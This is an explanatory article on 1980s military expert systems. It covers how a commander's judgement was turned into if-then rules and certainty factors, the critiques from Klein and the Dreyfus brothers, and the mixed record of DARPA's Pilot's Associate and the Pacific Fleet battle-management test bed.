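# Military expert systems and the proposal that machines become equal partners in battlefield decisions

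## Command decisions and the appeal of expert systems

A military expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions about a military situation by applying rules taken from experienced officers and other specialists. Armed forces, especially those of the United States, began funding such programs on a large scale in the early 1980s. They hoped to put into software some of the commander's judgement, the ability to read a military situation and choose a sound action when information is incomplete and time is short. The programs intended for headquarters were decision aids, which inform or advise a commander but have no authority of their own. A later, bolder proposal would make the machine the commander's equal partner, with its view counting as much as the commander's in reaching a decision.

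### From reports to an order

Suppose a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, must keep an enemy division away from a road junction until Friday, when reinforcements arrive. A river runs fifteen kilometres in front of the junction, with a bridge in the north and a ford thirty kilometres to the south. The brigade commander then has to choose where to defend.

The commander has a staff of officers for areas such as intelligence, operations, supply, artillery and engineering. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a 2020 handbook for staff officers, describes their job as helping the commander understand the situation, make and carry out decisions, control the operation and judge its progress. Each section keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated record of facts, assumptions, the state of its own forces, enemy activity and recommendations. At the river, the intelligence section logs a sighting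 of bridging vehicles opposite the northern bridge and assumes for now that they are not decoys. The engineers report that a dry month has made the southern ford passable for tanks. The supply section has enough artillery ammunition for two days of heavy firing.

The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a manual on command and staff work, divides planning into seven steps: receiving the mission, analysing it, developing courses of action, testing them, comparing them, approving one and writing the order. After the analysis, the commander approves a mission statement (who, what, when, where and why) and issues an "intent", usually three to five sentences on the purpose of the operation and the situation it should produce. The commander can also tell the staff which options not to consider.

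A course of action is a complete option for what a force will do, with which units, where and when. The staff at the river might draw up three. The brigade could line the whole bank with its three battalions. It could put two battalions at the northern bridge, watch the ford with patrols and keep the third battalion in reserve. Or it could give up the bank and fight from a ridge six kilometres back, with artillery striking the enemy division while half of it is still across the river.

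The U.S. Army sets five tests for each option. The option must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in its likely losses and risks, suitable to the commander's intent, different enough from the others to be worth considering, and complete. A plan to mine the whole bank fails the first test if the brigade has only enough mines for eight kilometres. The ridge option is suitable only because the aim is to protect the junction. If the mission were to stop any crossing, as in the manual's example of a unit that must keep an enemy brigade from crossing the "Blue River", the staff would have to drop the ridge option.

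The staff then war-games the surviving options against possible enemy actions and compares them on weighted criteria that the commander approved beforehand. Fixing the criteria early prevents anyone from adjusting them later to favour a preferred plan. But the weighted scores don't settle the choice. The second option might score best if the enemy crosses in the north and worst if the bridging vehicles are a feint, and the scoring table doesn't include how likely a feint is. The commander has to judge that from limited evidence, such as how this enemy behaved last month, how tired the northern battalion is, and whether the sighting came too easily. Once the commander has chosen, the staff writes the order that tells each battalion where to be, by when and for what purpose.

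Officers have traditionally called this reasoning the commander's estimate of the situation. An article from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes it as a logical process that considers every factor bearing on the mission. According to the article, staffs emphasize risk management so heavily that they prize caution above boldness. If that is right, a program built from staff products could reproduce that caution along with the expertise.

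The full process is slow. The U.S. Army moved its planning chapters into a new manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), but kept the method. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a Center for Army Lessons Learned paper on large-scale combat, still calls it the primary planning process for a division, the formation above a brigade, and estimates that a properly manned planning cell needs about two days to complete it. When commanders have far less time, the Army expects them to rely on more intuitive techniques, which are also the hardest part of their work to write down.

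### What makes a program an expert system

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, gave a very broad early definition of an expert system in *Strategic Computing* (1983), its plan for a ten-year programme. It defined one as the codification, as computer rules, of "any process that people use to reason, plan, or make decisions". The Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, described the structure more exactly in *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984). In its description, the designers take the human's expertise out of the program logic and store it in a separate knowledge base.

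The knowledge base holds a specialist's general knowledge as statements and if-then rules. Enyart (1983) gave an example of each in *Artificial Intelligence Applied to the Command, Control, Communications, and Intelligence*, a study written at the US Army War College. The statement was that a MiG-23 fighter has a top speed of 1,350 knots. The rule was that if a MiG-23 is west of the East German border, the system should alert NATO's supreme commander in Europe.

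A second store holds the facts of the case and changes with every incoming report. The inference engine applies the rules to these facts. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Computer Systems in the Army* (Hanson, 1992) defined it as the component that accesses, selects and executes the rules. In each cycle, the engine looks for rules whose conditions match the facts, picks one if several match, and carries it out, which often adds a new fact that satisfies the conditions of other rules. The last part, the explanation facility, retraces the rules and facts behind a conclusion for the user.

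At the river, the knowledge base might contain a rule that if bridging equipment and artillery gather in the same sector, that sector is the likely main crossing. Another rule might be to move the reserve if it is more than two hours from that crossing. Two reports from the north trigger the first rule. Its conclusion, together with the position of the reserve, triggers the second, and the program advises the commander to move the reserve north. An officer who asks why is shown both rules and the reports, and can see that the advice is unsupported if the vehicles are decoys.

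Many such rules are heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing the right answer. In Enyart's example, an analyst trying to identify an aircraft over the North Atlantic on course for Cuba searches only the long-range types, because no fighter could get that far.

By contrast, an ordinary program that computes how long the brigade needs to reach the river takes distances and speeds, runs through a fixed sequence of steps and prints a time. If a situation arises that its designers did not foresee, somebody has to rewrite it. DARPA illustrated the problem with a story from a recent war. A computer-controlled radar could follow aircraft through manoeuvres and ignore decoys. Then the other side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group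 and lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but the troops in the field could not enter it. Programmers at home wrote and tested new software, which then had to be flown out, and even as a crash effort this took several days. DARPA argued that users of an expert system could change the knowledge base quickly and leave the rest of the program alone.

DARPA also promised that such systems would not be "black boxes", because they could explain their reasoning. Enyart was more cautious. Because the rules are not linked to one another, a person can find it hard to follow the program's path through them. It is easy to list the two rules behind a piece of advice, but harder to foresee what several thousand will do together.

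Nobody writes the rules for a model trained on data. Its developers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. An officer who disagrees with the result cannot find the mistaken rule and delete it. Such models were hardly an option for command decisions around 1980, so people had to supply whatever knowledge a machine would use. Enyart reported that researchers had made very little progress with learning, and that AI systems in general showed no noticeable sign of it.

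### Why armed forces wanted them around 1980

The first complaint in the documents of the time is too much information. Over the preceding fifteen years the US services had bought sensors that could collect and forward reports in great volume, and the command centres that received the reports could barely process them, if at all. Analysts who had to read the material themselves fell behind in picking out what was essential. According to Enyart, the problem recurred in every US military exercise and was the reason US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, had asked for his study. He found it ironic that earlier automation had produced the flood of information, that coping with it would take more automation, and that the extra computers needed specialists to keep them running.

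DARPA also argued that commanders had less time to decide. Faster weapons with longer range had sped up battles, while deception and camouflage made timely information harder to get. Greater uncertainty forced staffs to consider more options, so headquarters grew larger just when they needed to be quicker. In the extreme case, defence against nuclear missiles, DARPA expected that people would have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

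The documents also point to a shortage of experienced people, though the evidence is thinner. Enyart gave the limited number of experienced personnel as one of his reasons for looking at artificial intelligence, but he meant the people who analyse incoming material. DARPA proposed a "pilot's associate", a cockpit assistant that would use tactics learned from veterans to help a novice through the first day of combat. Neither case is about commanders. Extending the argument to them means deciding whose judgement is worth copying, and armed forces have generally used promotion as the guide. The shortage has lasted. The U.S. Army handbook of 2020 still lists constant personnel changes and lack of time among a staff's difficulties, and Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced a new handbook as an attempt to reverse poor planning performance in exercises.

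For headquarters, DARPA proposed a battle management system, a program to track a battle and assign forces and weapons as it develops. The first was to serve an aircraft carrier and its escorts. It would display the situation, rank guesses about the enemy's intentions and give reasons for the ranking, generate courses of action, simulate the likely outcome of each and explain their merits. The commander's only task would be to choose one. The system would then write and distribute the plan, compare events with the simulation and warn when the plan needed changing. These tasks make up most of the staff's work at the river. DARPA acknowledged that no existing system directly helped with generating options or weighing uncertainty. It estimated that this one would need about 20,000 rules, when expert systems of the day averaged about 2,000.

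The Defense Science Board also placed battle management among the seven military uses with the highest payoff, and *Expert system technology for the military*, an article in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, covered uses from repairing equipment and reading radar images to managing a battle with groups of expert systems working together. But the board's members disagreed openly about how soon any of this could work. Their report contrasted a laboratory demonstration, using 100 rules and allowing a day to respond, with a life-or-death application using 10,000 rules and allowing one second. No one had shown that the systems would be worth the money, either. When Central Command asked Enyart about costs and benefits, he replied that the question could not yet be answered.

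Some soldiers doubted that software should have any part in the decision itself. John Cushman, a retired lieutenant general whose work Enyart drew on, described command as a cycle of sensing the situation, deciding what to do, issuing orders and sensing again. He thought computers could help with sensing and transmit orders, but that deciding was, for the present, among the "matters for people alone, not for computers". He allowed that this might change in the distant future, once researchers understood far better how commanders reach their judgements in battle.

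### From 1983 to the 2020s

DARPA issued its plan on 28 October 1983 and expected to spend about 600 million dollars in the first five years. The plan's three initial applications were the carrier system, the pilot's associate and a vehicle that could drive itself across country. According to the defence and strategy outlet War on the Rocks, the programme ran until 1993 and cost over a billion dollars.

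In the 1990s developers turned to narrower planning tools. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, funded by DARPA and introduced in 1991, dealt with logistics, the movement and supply of forces. In the 2000s developers returned to the commander's decisions, with software to help a staff sketch and simulate courses of action. In the 2020s they turned to models trained on data, including large language models like those behind commercial chatbots. These can draft a course of action from a text description of the situation, without hand-written rules about features such as rivers.

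## How a commander's judgement is turned into rules

Knowledge engineering is the work of drawing a specialist's knowledge from interviews and cases and putting it into a form that a program can use. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum coined the term, according to the chapter *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. The chapter is by the makers of MYCIN, an early expert system that advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. In their scheme, a knowledge engineer helps an expert build a program for other people to use.

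*Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (Davis, 1984) gives a less respectful account, in which the engineer "finds himself a tame expert, bleeds the expert dry of rules", builds a system, tries it out on the same expert and refines the result. Davis directed an automated war-gaming programme at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon.

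### From an interview to a set of rules

In an invented example, a team wants a program that will tell a brigade commander where an enemy division intends to cross a river. The team starts by choosing an expert, a retired colonel who has defended rivers in many exercises. Davis wrote that the expert must be knowledgeable, patient and dedicated, which excludes many serving commanders because they can't spare the months the work takes. The choice matters even among officers of suitable rank, because experts differ. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter by MYCIN's makers, reprints a 1976 message from their colleague Jan Aikins. In it, Aikins passed on a Stanford professor's warning that even if the specialists at Stanford could agree on how strong each rule was, those on the East Coast probably would not.

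The team can't simply copy the rules out of a manual. Kleiner and Carey gathered knowledge for a DARPA simulation in which software played the commanders of tank and helicopter companies. They reported in *Knowledge Acquisition in Support of Artificial Intelligence* (1996) that the Army's publications explained what a commander must do, but not how a commander thinks while deciding.

The engineer interviews the colonel about past cases instead of asking for his rules. They take the hardest river defence the colonel remembers and go through it decision by decision. The psychologist Gary Klein developed a technique of this kind, the critical decision method, with US Army funding. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes how the interviewer concentrates on the difficult moments and asks about the cues, patterns and inferences behind each choice. The colonel first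 says it was obvious that the enemy would cross in the north. When the engineer asks what he had seen by then, he mentions bridging vehicles and, after some thought, artillery that had moved up behind them.

Next, the colonel thinks aloud about new cases. For each one, the engineer gives him a map and a set of reports, records what he says, and then changes one fact at a time. When the engineer moves most of the enemy's patrols to the southern ford but leaves the vehicles and guns in the north, the colonel hesitates, although he never mentioned patrols in the interview.

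The engineer can now write three if-then rules, each with a number for its strength:

- If bridging vehicles gather in a sector, the main attack is in that sector (0.6).
- If artillery moves up behind a sector, the main attack is in that sector (0.5).
- If most enemy patrols are in a different sector, the main attack is in that sector (-0.4).

For each task of a company commander, Kleiner and Carey wrote a module that listed the decisions to make, how they affect one another, what information each one needs and where it comes from, and the orders or messages that must result. They grouped the variables under the Army's standard headings of mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time. The software developers still had questions, most often about how a commander thinks up courses of action, so Kleiner and Carey wrote a tutorial in which the developers had to work out courses of action themselves.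 Some people were concerned that the tutorial did not reduce the process to flowcharts, but the developers went on to program the process with considerable success.

To test the rules, the engineer runs the program on new cases, has the colonel decide the same cases separately, and compares the answers. The cases have to cover a wide enough range of situations. Kleiner and Carey drew up a matrix of four missions (attack, defend, delay and advance to contact), expected and unexpected force ratios, two to six platoons, and different terrain and time limits. They also graded the tasks so that a simulated commander could progress from rudimentary to "apprentice" to competent.

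When the program and the colonel disagree, the engineer revises the rules. The engineer can adjust a number until the answer comes out right, but the same number also affects other cases. Victor Yu, who wrote MYCIN's meningitis rules, stopped adjusting numbers once he had settled on a scale, and looked for missing information when he disliked a result. His colleague Bill Clancey doubted that anyone could weigh a fact independently of its context, since two weak clues might support a conclusion in one case and make no sense together in another.

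### What the numbers mean

MYCIN's makers added numbers to their rules because the doctors they interviewed kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". These numbers, called certainty factors, range from -1 (the evidence disproves the conclusion) to 1 (the evidence proves it), and 0 means the evidence doesn't change belief in the conclusion.

At the invented river, reports of bridging vehicles and artillery arrive from the north. The first rule gives the conclusion "the main attack is in the north" a certainty factor of 0.6. The second rule has a strength of 0.5, so it adds half of the remaining distance to 1, giving 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 - 0.6) = 0.8. Patrols then appear at the ford, which counts against the conclusion with a factor of -0.4. When evidence conflicts, the program adds the two factors and divides the sum by one minus the smaller absolute value, giving (0.8 - 0.4)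 / (1 - 0.4) = 0.67. Another rule might recommend, with a strength of 0.9, moving the reserve towards the main attack. The program multiplies that strength by the conclusion's 0.67 and recommends the move with a certainty factor of 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6.

The division was a later fix. MYCIN originally just subtracted, which would have given 0.4 at the river and meant that one contrary rule could cancel any number of supporting ones. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold under which MYCIN disregarded a conclusion. With the new formula, the same evidence leaves about 0.99.

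A certainty factor of 0.67 does not mean that the attack will come in the north two times out of three. It measures a change in belief, so it leaves out how likely a northern attack was before any report came in. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, translated the numbers into likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the conclusion is false. A positive certainty factor c corresponds to a ratio of 1 / (1 - c), and a negative one to 1 + c. To combine evidence, one multiplies the ratios, and the results match the program's:

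| Report (invented) | Certainty factor | Combined so far | Likelihood ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging vehicles in the north | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Artillery in the north | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 |
| Patrols at the ford | -0.4 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 3 |

Together, the three reports triple the odds of a northern attack. If the commander had thought the attack 50% likely, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If earlier intelligence had suggested a probability of only 20%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%, but the program prints 0.67 in both cases.

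MYCIN's makers had first defined certainty factors differently, as the share of the remaining doubt that supporting evidence removes, or the share of the existing belief that contrary evidence removes. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that under this definition the result depends on the order of the reports, although a commander's estimate should not depend on which patrol reported first. Starting from a probability of 0.4, supporting evidence of 0.7 followed by contrary evidence of -0.5 gives 0.41, while the same evidence in reverse order gives 0.76.

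Likelihood ratios remove that fault, but multiplying them is valid only if the reports are independent of one another, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Heckerman gives the example of the Chernobyl disaster, where radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths all came from the same source. The certainty-factor formula would treat them as three separate pieces of evidence. Deception creates the same problem at the river. If the enemy sends vehicles and guns north as a feint, both reports result from a single decision, and the program counts it twice. Heckerman also showed that the independence conditions are almost impossible to meet when there are more than two possible answers, as there would be if the enemy could also cross at a third site.

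Experts also find it hard to supply the numbers. MYCIN's developers asked them vague questions, such as "How strongly does E confirm H?", where E is the evidence and H the hypothesis. The rules also run from effect to cause, while people find it easier to judge from cause to effect. The colonel could probably say how often an army that is about to cross brings up bridging vehicles. He would find it harder to say how strongly the vehicles point to a crossing, because that also depends on how often armies move them for other reasons.

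One alternative is to use Bayesian methods, such as the belief networks Heckerman recommends. These start from a prior probability and record which facts depend on which. Another is Dempster-Shafer theory, which *Expert system technology for the military* also covers. It lets an expert assign belief to a group of possibilities, such as "the bridge or the ford", without dividing it between them.

For MYCIN, the flaws made little practical difference. Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the rules' certainty factors to coarser scales. Rounding to the nearest third left the treatment unchanged in nine cases, and allowing only 0, 0.5 and 1 left it unchanged in seven. But *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this stability largely to the fact that one drug works against many organisms. A brigade has nothing comparable, since a reserve at the northern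 bridge can't also defend a ford thirty kilometres away.

### Whether experts use the rules they recite

The main objection to knowledge engineering is that the rules commanders recite in an interview may not be what guides their decisions. Experienced commanders mostly recognise a situation and act on the first workable option that occurs to them. This recognition is partly tacit, meaning that it relies on knowledge they cannot fully put into words. A program built from their stated rules may therefore lack whatever makes them good commanders.

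The first evidence that commanders decide by recognising situations came from firefighting. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army, interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents and expected to find them weighing a few options. Fewer than 12% of the 156 decisions they examined showed any sign of such a comparison. In more than 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical of a kind and took the usual action for that kind. Most of the decisions took less than a minute.

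The researchers turned these findings into the recognition-primed decision model, in which a commander who recognises a situation also knows what to expect next, which cues to watch, which goals are realistic and what people usually do. If something doesn't fit, the commander tries to build a story that explains it. Before acting, the commander may imagine carrying out the usual response and fix any weakness, going on to the next most typical response only if that fails. The colonel might picture the reserve driving to the northern bridge, realise that enemy guns can reach the road, and send the reserve behind the ridge instead, improving his plan without devising a second one.

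The military evidence is similar. Klein reports that officers handling real air-defence incidents on US Navy cruisers compared options less than 5% of the time. In *How We Decide*, the Marine Corps reservist John Schmitt says he could remember comparing two options side by side only once in twelve years as an infantryman, and even then he went with his intuition. Athens (1992), in *Unravelling the Mystery of Battlefield Coup d'Oeil*, checked the model against the memoirs of the British field marshal William Slim and the Israeli general Avraham Adan and found that it explained much of how they decided. Memoirs are weak evidence, though, and Athens acknowledged that most of the research had been on chess players, firefighters and executives.

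Much of this evidence consists of people describing their own thinking, and Klein concedes that they may distort it, for example through poor memory. This is a problem for the objection that experts cannot say what guides them, because it relies on experts' own reports that they compared nothing. A chess experiment by Klein and others depends less on such reports. The researchers gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions and noted the first move each player mentioned in each position. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves playable (about one in six), but 41 of the players' 64 first moves (about two in three) were among those 20. This suggests that an experienced person's first idea is often a good one.

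Klein also describes limits to the model. People tend to compare options when they have plenty of time, lack experience, must justify the choice to others or need the best answer rather than a workable one. A division staff with two days to plan is in that position. The objection therefore applies mostly to decisions made during the fighting and less to the planning beforehand.

Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells a case of tacit knowledge from the fire research. A lieutenant's crew twice sprayed water on flames in the corner of a living room, with no effect. The lieutenant noticed that the room had grown much hotter and oddly quiet, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor collapsed a minute after they had regrouped outside.

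A patient interviewer could turn this into a rule to leave if the fire doesn't react to water and the room is hotter and quieter than the flames explain. Some tacit knowledge can therefore be recovered, and *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) is an Army report on how to do it. But a program would need figures for how hot and how quiet a room with such flames should be, and the lieutenant could not have supplied them. Soldiers have long called this ability to take in a situation at a glance coup d'oeil. Athens reviewed what military thinkers from Sun Tzu to T. E. Lawrence had written about it and found that commanders who have it cannot adequately explain how they decide.

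The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, went further and argued that experts don't follow rules at all, even unconsciously. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report for the US Air Force, describes how a pilot learns. A novice reads the instruments and applies rules to them. A competent pilot recognises patterns, such as being close to a stall, that an instructor can teach only by pointing out examples. A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in terms of a goal, such as landing safely, but still uses maxims to work out what to do. An expert responds to the situation with the right action without having to work it out. Mastery, the fifth stage, is the same ability in moments of complete absorption. Expert pilots who suddenly reflect on what they are doing fly worse.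 If the brothers are right, a colonel who recites rules is going back to what he learned as a beginner.

The argument that experts have no rules drew support from a reasoning experiment in which people had to decide which items to turn over to check a rule. Of 24 people, 7 got it right when the task used arbitrary symbols and 22 did when it used sealed envelopes and postage stamps, although the logic was the same. The result suggests that people lean on concrete experience, but the participants were not experts, so it can't show that experts have no rules.

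Feigenbaum replied that an expert's rules are "compiled", like the steps of tying a shoe, which people once had to think about and now carry out without attention. *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus (first published in 1986), cited Feigenbaum's own experience as evidence against this. When he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree and then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't true. At that point, Feigenbaum complained, the knowledge threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". The brothers thought that the special cases were the expertise, so there was no shorter list of rules to find. Interviews cannot settle the matter, because an expert who has forgotten the rules and an expert who never used any will give much the same answers. Dreyfus nevertheless concluded that expertise "cannot be captured in rule-based expert systems".

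### Matching the decision without copying the thinking

Developers can accept most of this and continue, because a program doesn't have to think like an expert to decide as well as one. MYCIN's developers took this position early. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes pressed them to say whether they were modelling how doctors think or how doctors ought to think, they replied that they were doing neither. They wanted a program whose decisions were as good as the experts' and made sense to doctors. Heckerman notes that they defended certainty factors by showing that MYCIN performed as well as specialists.

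The Dreyfus brothers had argued that a program could outdo beginners but never rival the experts whose rules it applied. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through vastly more positions than any person could. The match became the best-known support for the reply that a machine can match experts without thinking as they do, and it showed that this was possible. But Deep Blue's strength came mainly from search and much less from anything grandmasters had said in interviews, so its victory left open whether a program could match experts by applying the rules they recite.

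The reply also depends on being able to tell a good decision from a bad one. A chess game has a winner and a panel of specialists can judge a prescription, but a battle happens only once, and a sound decision can still end in defeat. Schmitt quotes General George Patton: "There is no approved solution to any tactical situation." Klein's research avoids this problem by treating what experienced people do as the standard. If the developers of a military program do the same, "as good as the experts" means "in agreement with the officers we chose", and the program is scored as correct even when it copies those officers' mistakes.

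### A case that no rule covers

Suppose a hard frost covers the invented river with ice thick enough for infantry and light vehicles. The bridging vehicles and the artillery are still in the north, and the patrols are still at the ford. The enemy's first wave no longer needs a bridge or a ford, so the bridging vehicles are now much weaker evidence of where it will cross. But no rule refers to ice, so all three still apply and the program reports the same 0.67 for the north as it did the day before.

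This weakness is called brittleness. A program works well on cases its rules cover but can fail badly, and without warning, on cases just outside them. Klein reports similar trouble with another kind of decision aid, which scored options by formula. These aids became less helpful as problems grew more complex, when people most needed help.

The colonel may never have defended a frozen river either. He could make the same mistake as the program, seeing the familiar signs of a northern crossing and looking no further. But he knows from ordinary life that thick ice bears weight, and he can imagine infantry walking across at night between his outposts. Battle requires this everyday common sense, unlike the fields where Dreyfus and Dreyfus observed that expert systems did well, such as interpreting blood tests.

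Storing cases instead of rules doesn't remove the problem. An early program in Davis's war games, which played the Soviet side, stored actions for a fairly small number of situations. It described each situation by fifteen features, such as where the conflict was and how far it had escalated. For a new situation, it measured the distance to every stored one and took the action stored for the nearest. This method could always produce an answer, but if none of the fifteen features recorded ice, the program treated a frozen river the same as an open one.

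Once someone has spotted the gap, the engineer can repair it as easily as DARPA had promised, by adding a rule that bridging vehicles matter little when the ice will bear troops. Spotting the gap is harder, because a test matrix like Kleiner and Carey's can reveal gaps only in the conditions its designers thought to vary. The commander or a staff officer has to catch the rest during the battle, by noticing, for example, that the river has frozen and that the program's advice doesn't account for it.

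## What the military systems achieved

In the mid-1980s very few expert systems had left the laboratory. In *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, a review for the US Air Force, Martin (1986) examined a catalogue of 179 systems and found that more than half were research prototypes and only nine were on the market. DARPA was about to put expert systems into cockpits and headquarters at a time when hardly anyone used them for daily work.

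The military programs were good at searching, calculating and scheduling. They tracked which ships were ready for sea and worked out routes and timetables faster than a staff could. They reproduced much less of a commander's judgement, and some of the most successful programs were not designed to do so.

Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the fullest account of the 1980s programmes. DARPA commissioned the history and then stopped funding it. The two historians saw many internal records but never got all the files they asked for.

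### Pilot's Associate

DARPA's 1983 plan described its cockpit assistant only vaguely, so the agency paid for studies to define the assistant's components. The resulting design had five expert systems that would run together and share information. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, sort them into two assessors, two planners and a pilot interface. One assessor monitored the aircraft's systems, such as fuel, while the other tracked outside threats. One planner handled the overall mission and the other handled immediate tactics. The interface selected what to show the pilot and took the pilot's requests.

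According to *The Pilot's Associate* (1987), DARPA also wanted the project to serve as a demanding application for testing its basic research in areas such as speech processing and parallel computing, and to show the researchers what to work on next. The designers could therefore plan for computers that did not exist yet.

In February 1986, two teams won contracts. Lockheed led eight companies and universities on a $13.2 million contract for an air-to-air combat system. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies on an $8.8 million contract for a ground-attack system. Both firms also invested their own money because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

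Lockheed demonstrated its system in March 1988 in a simulated cockpit. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. At that rate, advice for the last twenty seconds before a missile arrives would take two minutes. The developers expected much faster parallel computers within a few years, so the delay didn't alarm them. Carl Lizza, an Air Force officer who managed the project, later called the demonstration "the pinnacle of the program".

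McDonnell's demonstration in June went far worse. Lizza and two fellow officers described it in a paper for AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO research conference. The system took two hours to compute one minute of flight, and only one of the six planned parts of the mission ran on fully integrated software. The team had designed its rules for a massively parallel computer, so it had split the knowledge into very small rules, each with a single action, which multiplied the number of rules. But the software ran on a handful of ordinary machines, which had to stop after every simulation step and copy their changes to one another.

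McDonnell rebuilt the system in five months, with larger rules and machines that no longer waited for each other. The new version ran in real time. Its pilot flew a simulated fighter at 200 feet and 450 knots towards a column of tanks. When an unexpected missile radar came on, the software planned a route around it. A message then changed the target, and the software planned a new low route behind hills. After the attack, it found a quick way out of range of another missile site.

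The Air Force officers called the system a "functional skeleton" and doubted that it had achieved real-time speed, because the team had computed the maps of dangerous areas before the flight. Its only tactical decision was whether to go around a new missile site or make a short, sharp evasion, and it based that choice mainly on how far away the site was. A pilot might also consider how much fuel is left, whether the crew at the site seems alert and how much the target matters.

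When run together, the five expert systems also sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice because each had its own objective, according to a history of the three applications by the Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation. In a hypothetical case, the mission planner might advise holding course to reach the target on time, while the tactics planner advises turning away from a missile site.

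Lockheed's solution was the plan-and-goal graph, a diagram that links each goal, such as surviving an attack, to the plans that could achieve it, and each plan to the smaller goals and actions it requires. The software matches the pilot's actions to those at the bottom of the graph and follows the links upward to infer the pilot's goal. If the pilot turns away and releases flares, the likely goal is to survive a missile attack, so the software can postpone advice about arriving on time. The graph made the advice more coherent, but it relied on guessing the pilot's intention, and a turn alone can be part of several plans.

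The software could never recognise certain manoeuvres by other aircraft or predict accurately where those aircraft would end up. It was therefore weak at the recognition and anticipation that, by Klein's account, experienced people mainly rely on. In a passage quoted by the Good Science Project, Banks and Lizza concluded that the original vision could not be carried out because there was too little research on reasoning under uncertainty and on modelling pilots. There were also no good methods for checking that such a system was correct.

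The project's sponsors had also changed its aims. In 1986 a presidential commission had urged DARPA to build prototypes that the services could use in the field, and Congress wanted results. Soon after Lockheed's success in March 1988, DARPA ordered the Air Force to stop exploring and build a working product for an existing aircraft, using available computers. According to Roland and Shiman, this ended any chance of a worthwhile system because the engineers had to fall back on conservative technology. Lockheed demonstrated the final version in June 1992, and DARPA and the Air Force declared it an "unqualified success". Lizza thought the behaviour of its cockpit displays was "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No air force unit was flying with a Pilot's Associate by the end of the decade.

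The project probably did lose its best ideas because of the change of direction. But that change doesn't explain the trouble with manoeuvres, which faster computers alone would not have fixed. The idea survived, and the US Army later paid for a helicopter version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, under a five-year research contract that *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* puts at $80 million.

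Edward Gliatti, who reviewed the NATO conference for AGARD, noted that expert systems for diagnosing faults in aircraft electronics were already in use, finding faults faster than other methods and reducing the training technicians needed. The systems for advising pilots, by contrast, had run only in laboratory simulations. A mechanic can replace a part and see whether the fault is gone, so developers of a diagnostic program soon learn which of its rules are wrong.

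### The Pacific Fleet's test bed

The Fleet Command Center Battle Management Program served the headquarters of the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. It too was to consist of five expert systems, and Roland and Shiman give both their tasks and their progress:

| Expert system | Task | State in late 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Monitor the readiness of ships and help assign them | In routine use for monitoring |
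| CASES | Compare the strength of US and hostile forces | Begun in August, nearly a year late |
| CAMPSIM | Simulate the outcome of different courses of action | Not begun |
| OPGEN | Draw up operations plans for a given strategy | Not begun |
| STRATUS | Help develop strategy for a whole theatre of war | Not begun |

The programme's best-known result is that FRESH, the Force Requirements Expert System, cut some tasks from fifteen hours of staff work to ninety minutes. These tasks involved keeping track of ships and finding suitable ones for an assignment.

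If a destroyer in the western Pacific breaks down and the fleet needs a replacement, the staff has to find out which ships carry the right equipment, which of them are in working order, how soon each could arrive and what duty each would have to leave. The facts are scattered across many reports, and moving one ship may leave a gap that a second ship has to fill. A program can search all this quickly and without forgetting a ship, though setting up the search takes the expertise of an experienced staff officer. The admiral still has to decide whether the disabled destroyer's duty matters enough to leave another area without its escort.

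The three systems closest to the admiral's own work, which simulated campaigns, wrote plans and proposed strategy, had not been started when FRESH became well known. The tenfold saving is therefore good evidence that an expert system could speed up a headquarters, but it is almost no help in judging whether one could reproduce an admiral's judgement.

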